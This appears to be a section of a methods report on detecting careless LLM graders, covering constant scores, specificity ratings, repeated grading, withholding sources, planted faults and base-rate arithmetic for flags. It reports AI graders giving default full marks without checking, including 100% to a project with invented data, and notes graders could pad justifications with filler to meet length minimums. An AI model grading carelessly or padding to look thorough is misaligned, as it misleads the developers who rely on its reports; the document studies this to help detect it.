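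In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) checked graders' raw scores for missing, off-scale, duplicated and constant values before using them. Two small models, each trained on three different amounts of data, had written coaching feedback for 200 dental hygiene scenarios, which gave six sets of 200 responses. Five graders scored every response on seven qualities, such as relevance and safety.

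GPT-6.1 Sol gave every response in four of the six sets full marks for following instructions. These scores may have been deserved rather than given by default, because GPT-6.1 Sol could evidently take off marks when something was plainly wrong. The other two sets were the only ones with responses that had run into the length limit, and most of those 35 responses ended in repeated, unrelated or invented text. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the 35 responses an average of 0.714 out of 1 for following instructions, compared with 0.991 for the other 365 responses in those two sets.

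Granite-4.2-30B's relevance scores are more suspicious. It gave full marks for relevance to every response in two sets, and its average was almost the same for the 35 defective responses (0.979) as for the others (0.992). The other four graders scored the defective responses 0.37 to 0.55 lower on average. Granite's relevance scores therefore seem to depend little on what the response contains, though this doesn't show whether it didn't check for the defects or couldn't detect them.

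DeShong and colleagues flagged the constant scores but did not exclude any graders for them. They warn that nearly constant scores lower rank correlations and inflate exact agreement between graders. A developer who relies on exact agreement could therefore prefer a grader because it gives everything a 1.0.

Missing and off-scale scores can distort the other checks, though they are not in themselves signs of laziness. Qwen3.8-27B returned values between the permitted ones for 8.0% of its scores, and rounding them changes the modal share. Gemma-4-31B failed to return 1.6% of its scores. The missing scores were mostly for correctness and completeness and tended to occur when the prompt was long, so leaving them out removes some of the items that take the most reading.

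### Whether the justification is specific

A second model can rate whether each justification names something particular to the item. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives criteria for this. In that study, seven graders chose between a correct answer and one with a planted error, and explained their choice in two to four sentences. When a grader chose correctly, a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave a yes or no verdict on the explanation.

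For pairs with a planted error, an explanation passed only if it identified that error. It failed if it just called one answer more accurate or named a different error. For pairs without a planted error, an explanation passed if it named a substantive weakness in the rejected answer or a substantive strength that answer lacked. Generic praise failed, as did remarks only about surface features such as formatting or a confident tone.

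These criteria are for pairwise grading. When a grader gives a single score, a developer could check whether the justification names something in the item that would raise or lower its score under the rubric. For the biology answer, "Names chlorophyll, but claims it absorbs green light" would pass. "Partly correct" would fail because it names nothing specific, and "Clearly written" would fail because that rubric covers only the science.

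One person checked 120 of Claude's verdicts on explanations in the planted-error pairs and agreed with 110. In the other ten, Claude had failed an explanation that the person would have passed, and six of these concerned an important qualification missing from the answer. Claude's passes were therefore more reliable than its fails, particularly when the error was an omission. The person could see Claude's verdicts while checking them, which probably raised the agreement. Developers who don't know what errors their items contain have to use the other version of the criteria, which this check did not cover, so they should review a sample by hand.

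A finer scale doesn't necessarily help. In *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (Karjus, Leoste and Õun, 2026), GPT-5.4 rated how specific 2,988 pieces of AI feedback on students' essays were, from 1 to 5. It gave 91% of them a 4 and 8% a 5. Either the rating model had a default score or nearly all the feedback was similar, and in both cases the ratings can't identify careless comments. The ratings did shift when the course team changed the prompt to ask for more concrete feedback, with the share of 5s rising from 2% to 11%.

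*FeedEval* calculates specificity from the text. It takes the share of feedback sentences that refer to the essay, f, and the share of essay sentences that the feedback refers to, c, and combines them:

specificity = 2fc / (f + c)

If an essay has 20 sentences, a one-sentence justification that refers to one of them has f = 1 and c = 0.05, so its specificity is about 0.10. If feedback has ten sentences and eight of them each refer to a different essay sentence, then f = 0.8 and c = 0.4, which gives 0.53. The longer feedback scores higher mainly because it covers more of the essay. Rewarding coverage suits feedback meant to teach, but f alone is the better measure for detecting low effort, because a short justification can still score 1 on it.

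A grader that gives its score first can still write a specific justification to fit it.

### Grading the same item several times

The checks so far compare different items, some of which are harder to grade than others. A developer can control for difficulty by having the grader mark each item several times, in separate conversations and with some randomness in its output. If the items have reference scores, the developer can then check whether the shorter justifications for an item accompany less accurate scores.

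The model is:

errorᵢⱼ = aᵢ + b × log₂(lengthᵢⱼ) + noiseᵢⱼ

Here i is the item and j is the run. The item effect aᵢ gives each item its own starting level, and b is the change in error when the justification doubles in length. A negative b means that shorter justifications for the same item go with larger errors, as expected if short justifications are a sign of laziness.

No published study appears to have used this model on graders' justifications, but its form is standard. *NoeVera* (2026) used a similar regression, with a separate level for each task, to adjust scores for the length of the text being graded.

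Suppose a grader marks a clear answer and an ambiguous one twice each, on a scale that allows decimals:

| Answer | Words in justification | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, run 1 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Clear, run 2 | 40 | 0.2 |
| Ambiguous, run 1 | 40 | 1.2 |
| Ambiguous, run 2 | 80 | 1.0 |

For each answer, doubling the length of the justification goes with an error 0.2 smaller. A straight line through all four points shows the error rising by 0.3 per doubling, but only because the ambiguous answer has both longer justifications and larger errors. The item effect removes this difference between the answers, along with anything else that stays the same between runs, such as the length of the answer, so b comes out at −0.2.

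A positive b is also plausible. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, had four models each attempt a set of mathematics and science questions 20 times. Harder questions drew longer reasoning traces, but among attempts at the same question, the shorter ones were more often right. On competition mathematics, one model was right 63.4% of the time in its shortest attempts and 28.9% in its longest. These traces came from solving problems, but a grader may also write more when it is confused.

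The relationship may be nonlinear too. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also compared lengths within each question. On questions that a model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest near or just below the average length of its correct attempts, and lower for shorter or longer attempts. Length made little difference on the easiest and hardest questions. If graders behave the same way, b could be close to 0 even though the shortest justifications accompany inaccurate scores. Plotting the error for several bands of relative length would reveal this.

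### Why a negative b is not proof

The item effect removes differences between items, but not between the scores the grader gives the same item. Suppose a grader usually writes 60 words for a 3 and 20 for a 5, because a 3 has more faults to explain. In one run it gives an essay that deserves a 3 the correct score with 60 words, and in another it misses the faults and gives the essay a 5 with 20 words. The shorter justification goes with the larger error, so b is negative, even though both justifications are the usual length for their scores.

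Replacing length with relative length in the model largely fixes this. The two runs above would both have a relative length of 0, so they would not count as evidence of laziness. The evidence would come from incorrect scores of 5 whose justifications were short even for that score.

A negative b would still not show that writing less caused the error. If the grader gives the score first, the length of the justification can't have affected it. In either order, an early misreading may lead to both a wrong score and a short justification. To test for a cause, the developer has to change how much the grader reasons before it scores, as in the experiments on thinking modes.

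The result also depends on the reference score. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners on Thai Bar-Exam Free-Form Essays* (2026) reproduces one answer that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. The first examiner gave minimal credit because the answer left out the decisive legal provision, while the second considered the provision implicit. Two models gave the answer 5.5 and a third gave it 6. The 5.5 is more accurate if the reference score is 1, but the 6 is more accurate if it is 7. When examiners disagree this much, even the sign of b could depend on which one the developer chose, so each item needs scores from several examiners.

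This test can't detect laziness in a grader that consistently gives the same default score. If a grader gives an item a 5 in every run, its error never changes, so b is 0 however much the justification length varies. Alexander had graders mark each final submission three times. The three marks differed by almost 4 percentage points on average, but Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same mark all three times for 33% of submissions, compared with 12% across all graders. Alexander attributes Gemini's repeated marks to scores at the maximum.

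A grader's effort may show in how much its scores vary between runs. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), more reasoning made graders' scores more repeatable without changing the averages. When GPT-5.6 Luna regraded the same answer, the standard deviation of its scores was 0.080 at low effort and 0.038 at high effort. If the standard deviation rises after a change of settings, that is worth investigating, but a low one could come from either careful grading or repeating a default score.

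*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* describes a way to grade items repeatedly with fewer requests. Its rule is to next grade the item with the largest variance divided by the number of gradings so far. An item with a variance of 4 after eight gradings (0.5) comes before one with a variance of 0.6 after two (0.3). In the researchers' tests, this needed almost half as many gradings as the closest practical alternatives for the same worst-case error. But the rule estimates a grader's own average score, so it can't correct a grader that is consistently wrong.

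### Withholding and replacing material

A developer can test for a constant default score by changing the grader's input, for example by removing essential material. If the scores stay the same, the grader probably wasn't using that material. Other ways to change the input include swapping labels and comparing tied items directly, as in studies described earlier.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, ran the same graders with and without the source that a text had to match. In one example, a chatbot had retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The grader found nothing wrong with this reply in three runs without the passages, but when it was given them, it pointed out that the first passage gave a price range per square foot.

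The researchers also had three graders judge whether documents supported 1,100 claims. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims a grader flagged and the share of sound claims it left alone. Random guessing would score 0.5. The graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them, so all three were using the documents.

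On summaries of long documents, however, giving the grader the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the grader couldn't use a source of that length, but a grader that ignored the source would produce the same result. A developer could then supply only the relevant passages. On another dataset, a grader given only the three source sentences nearest each claim, or 11% of the source, kept 98% of the error detection it had with the whole source. If a grader succeeds with such an extract but fails with the full document, it can assess the claim once someone has found the evidence.

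A test that changes the source should check whether scores become better or worse, not just whether they change, because a grader can react to a source without reading it carefully. One grader made an average of 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer with no source, 7.5 with the correct source, and 20.9 with a source from a different item. It clearly reacted to the wrong source, but its grading got worse. These counts are unusually high partly because they combine complaints from three runs.

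Giving a grader more material can also make it less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues added a correct, human-written summary to the news article that other summaries were based on, balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618. The grader tended to flag accurate sentences that the extra summary didn't include. Only 32 of the 81 predictions the researchers tested met the thresholds they had set beforehand, so the measurements are more reliable than the theory behind them.

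*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) ran a similar test on 570 computer science exam submissions. When the prompt left out the reference solution, a small Gemini model's average error rose from 3.34 to 4.13 points. The model also went from marking 1.78 points too low on average to 3.30 too high. It had evidently been using the solution. Removing the grading guidelines or the detailed rubric made little difference, but this isn't good evidence that the model ignored them, because the solution may have contained much of the same information.

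The same model's error fell to 2.05 points with thinking switched on. This comes closer to showing that the grader could have done better, because thinking gave it no new information about the exam. On a subset of 100 submissions, a stronger Gemini model did not improve with thinking.

A more demanding test is to reverse the answer or the criterion and check whether the verdict changes. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had one model write pairs of medical answers, one meant to meet a criterion and the other to fail it. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When the researchers kept the answer and reversed the criterion, it did so in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. A small model wrote the reversed texts, so some pairs may not have differed as intended. The grader is also old and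 small, and may not have understood the differences.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides free software that developers can use for some of these tests. It changes a text's formatting, wording or length, or switches it from correct to incorrect or the reverse. None of the four graders tested in the paper was reliable on all four benchmarks.

### Planting known faults

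A developer can add faults to good items and check whether a grader finds them, as a careful one should. Alexander took a strong data science project and made seven copies, each with one fault. Seven graders marked the original and every copy three times. The table shows the average percentage marks for three of the graders and for all seven.

| Copy | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | Haiku 4.5 | All seven |
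|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82 | 92 | 100 | 95 |
| Invented data presented as real | 0 | 0 | 100 | 14 |
| Adjustment missing from the analysis | 77 | 77 | 100 | 90 |
| Wrong main result in the headline | 82 | 87 | 100 | 92 |
| Tests that check nothing | 80 | 88 | 100 | 92 |
| Wrong data source named | 83 | 90 | 100 | 93 |

Haiku 4.5 gave all eight versions 100%, including one with invented data, for which the rubric requires a 0. It had given other projects a 0, so it was able to score that low. You would expect this pattern from a grader that hadn't checked, but also from one that couldn't find these faults in a long submission.

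The small drops from the other graders are harder to interpret. Each remaining fault affected only some of the 26 criteria, so a drop of two or three points may have been the right penalty. These drops are also smaller than the usual difference between two gradings of the same project. It is therefore better to check whether the justification names the planted fault, using the criteria from *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, than to rely on the mark.

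A grader that flags every step would catch every planted error, so a test with planted errors needs a control. *EngTrace* (2025) planted 120 errors in engineering solutions and showed the grader each altered step and, separately, the original. An error counted as caught only if the grader flagged the altered step and accepted the original.

The test also needs repeated runs. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a conventional program found all 553 faults planted in records of research results. Two language model graders with the same evidence found 342 and 319. Over five runs, one grader gave a consistent verdict on 396 of 504 sets of evidence, and the other, which could use a calculator, did so on only 259.

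A developer can separate laziness from inability by having the grader regrade the items whose faults it missed, with more room to reason but no hint about where the faults are. If the grader finds the faults and still accepts the unaltered originals, it could have done better the first time. No published study appears to have combined these steps with a measure of justification length. Such a study would show how often short justifications accompany missed faults, which a developer needs to know before using length as a warning sign.

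### How many flagged grades are careless

Even a fairly good warning sign can be wrong most of the time if careless grades are uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 grades are careless. A rule that flags short justifications catches 70 of them, but it also flags 180 of the 900 careful grades:

| | Careless | Careful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 750 |
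| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 70 (28%) of the 250 grades the rule flags are careless. The rule flags 70% of careless grades and only 20% of careful ones, but careful grades are nine times as common.

The same rule would perform very differently with a grader that was careless more or less often. If only 20 of the 1,000 grades were careless, it would flag 14 of them and 196 careful ones, so about 7% of flagged grades would be careless. If 500 were careless, it would flag 350 of them and 100 careful ones, so about 78% of flagged grades would be careless. A developer who tests the rule on a batch with many planted careless grades will therefore overestimate how well it works in ordinary use.

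The flag is still useful for deciding what to regrade. In the original example, regrading the 250 flagged items would cover 70 careless grades, compared with about 25 for 250 items chosen at random. But rejecting the flagged grades outright would discard 180 careful ones and leave 30 careless ones in place.

A second check can narrow the list. Suppose a specificity rating fails 80% of careless justifications and 10% of careful ones. Of the 250 flagged grades, 56 careless and 18 careful ones would fail both checks, so 76% of the remaining list would be careless. This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, which is optimistic. A short justification has less room for specifics, so careful grades that fail the length check are more likely than other careful grades to fail the specificity check too.

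### Why a minimum length invites padding

Requiring justifications of at least 50 words doesn't ensure a more thorough assessment, because a grader can reach the minimum with filler. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which measured how much chatbots write beyond the shortest sufficient answer, lists typical filler, such as restating the question, adding general caveats and opening with stock phrases. A grader whose entire justification was "Partly correct" could add a sentence of each and give the same score.

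A minimum would also make length less useful for detecting low effort, because careless and careful justifications would now be about equally long.

Asking for evidence is a better approach. Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of a source and required the grader to cite one for each complaint. False complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of real errors the grader found fell by only half a percentage point. For essays, the prompt could ask for the phrase that most affected the score, and a program could confirm that the phrase appears in the essay. The prompt should also let the grader report having nothing to quote, so "The answer is blank" remains an acceptable justification for a 1.
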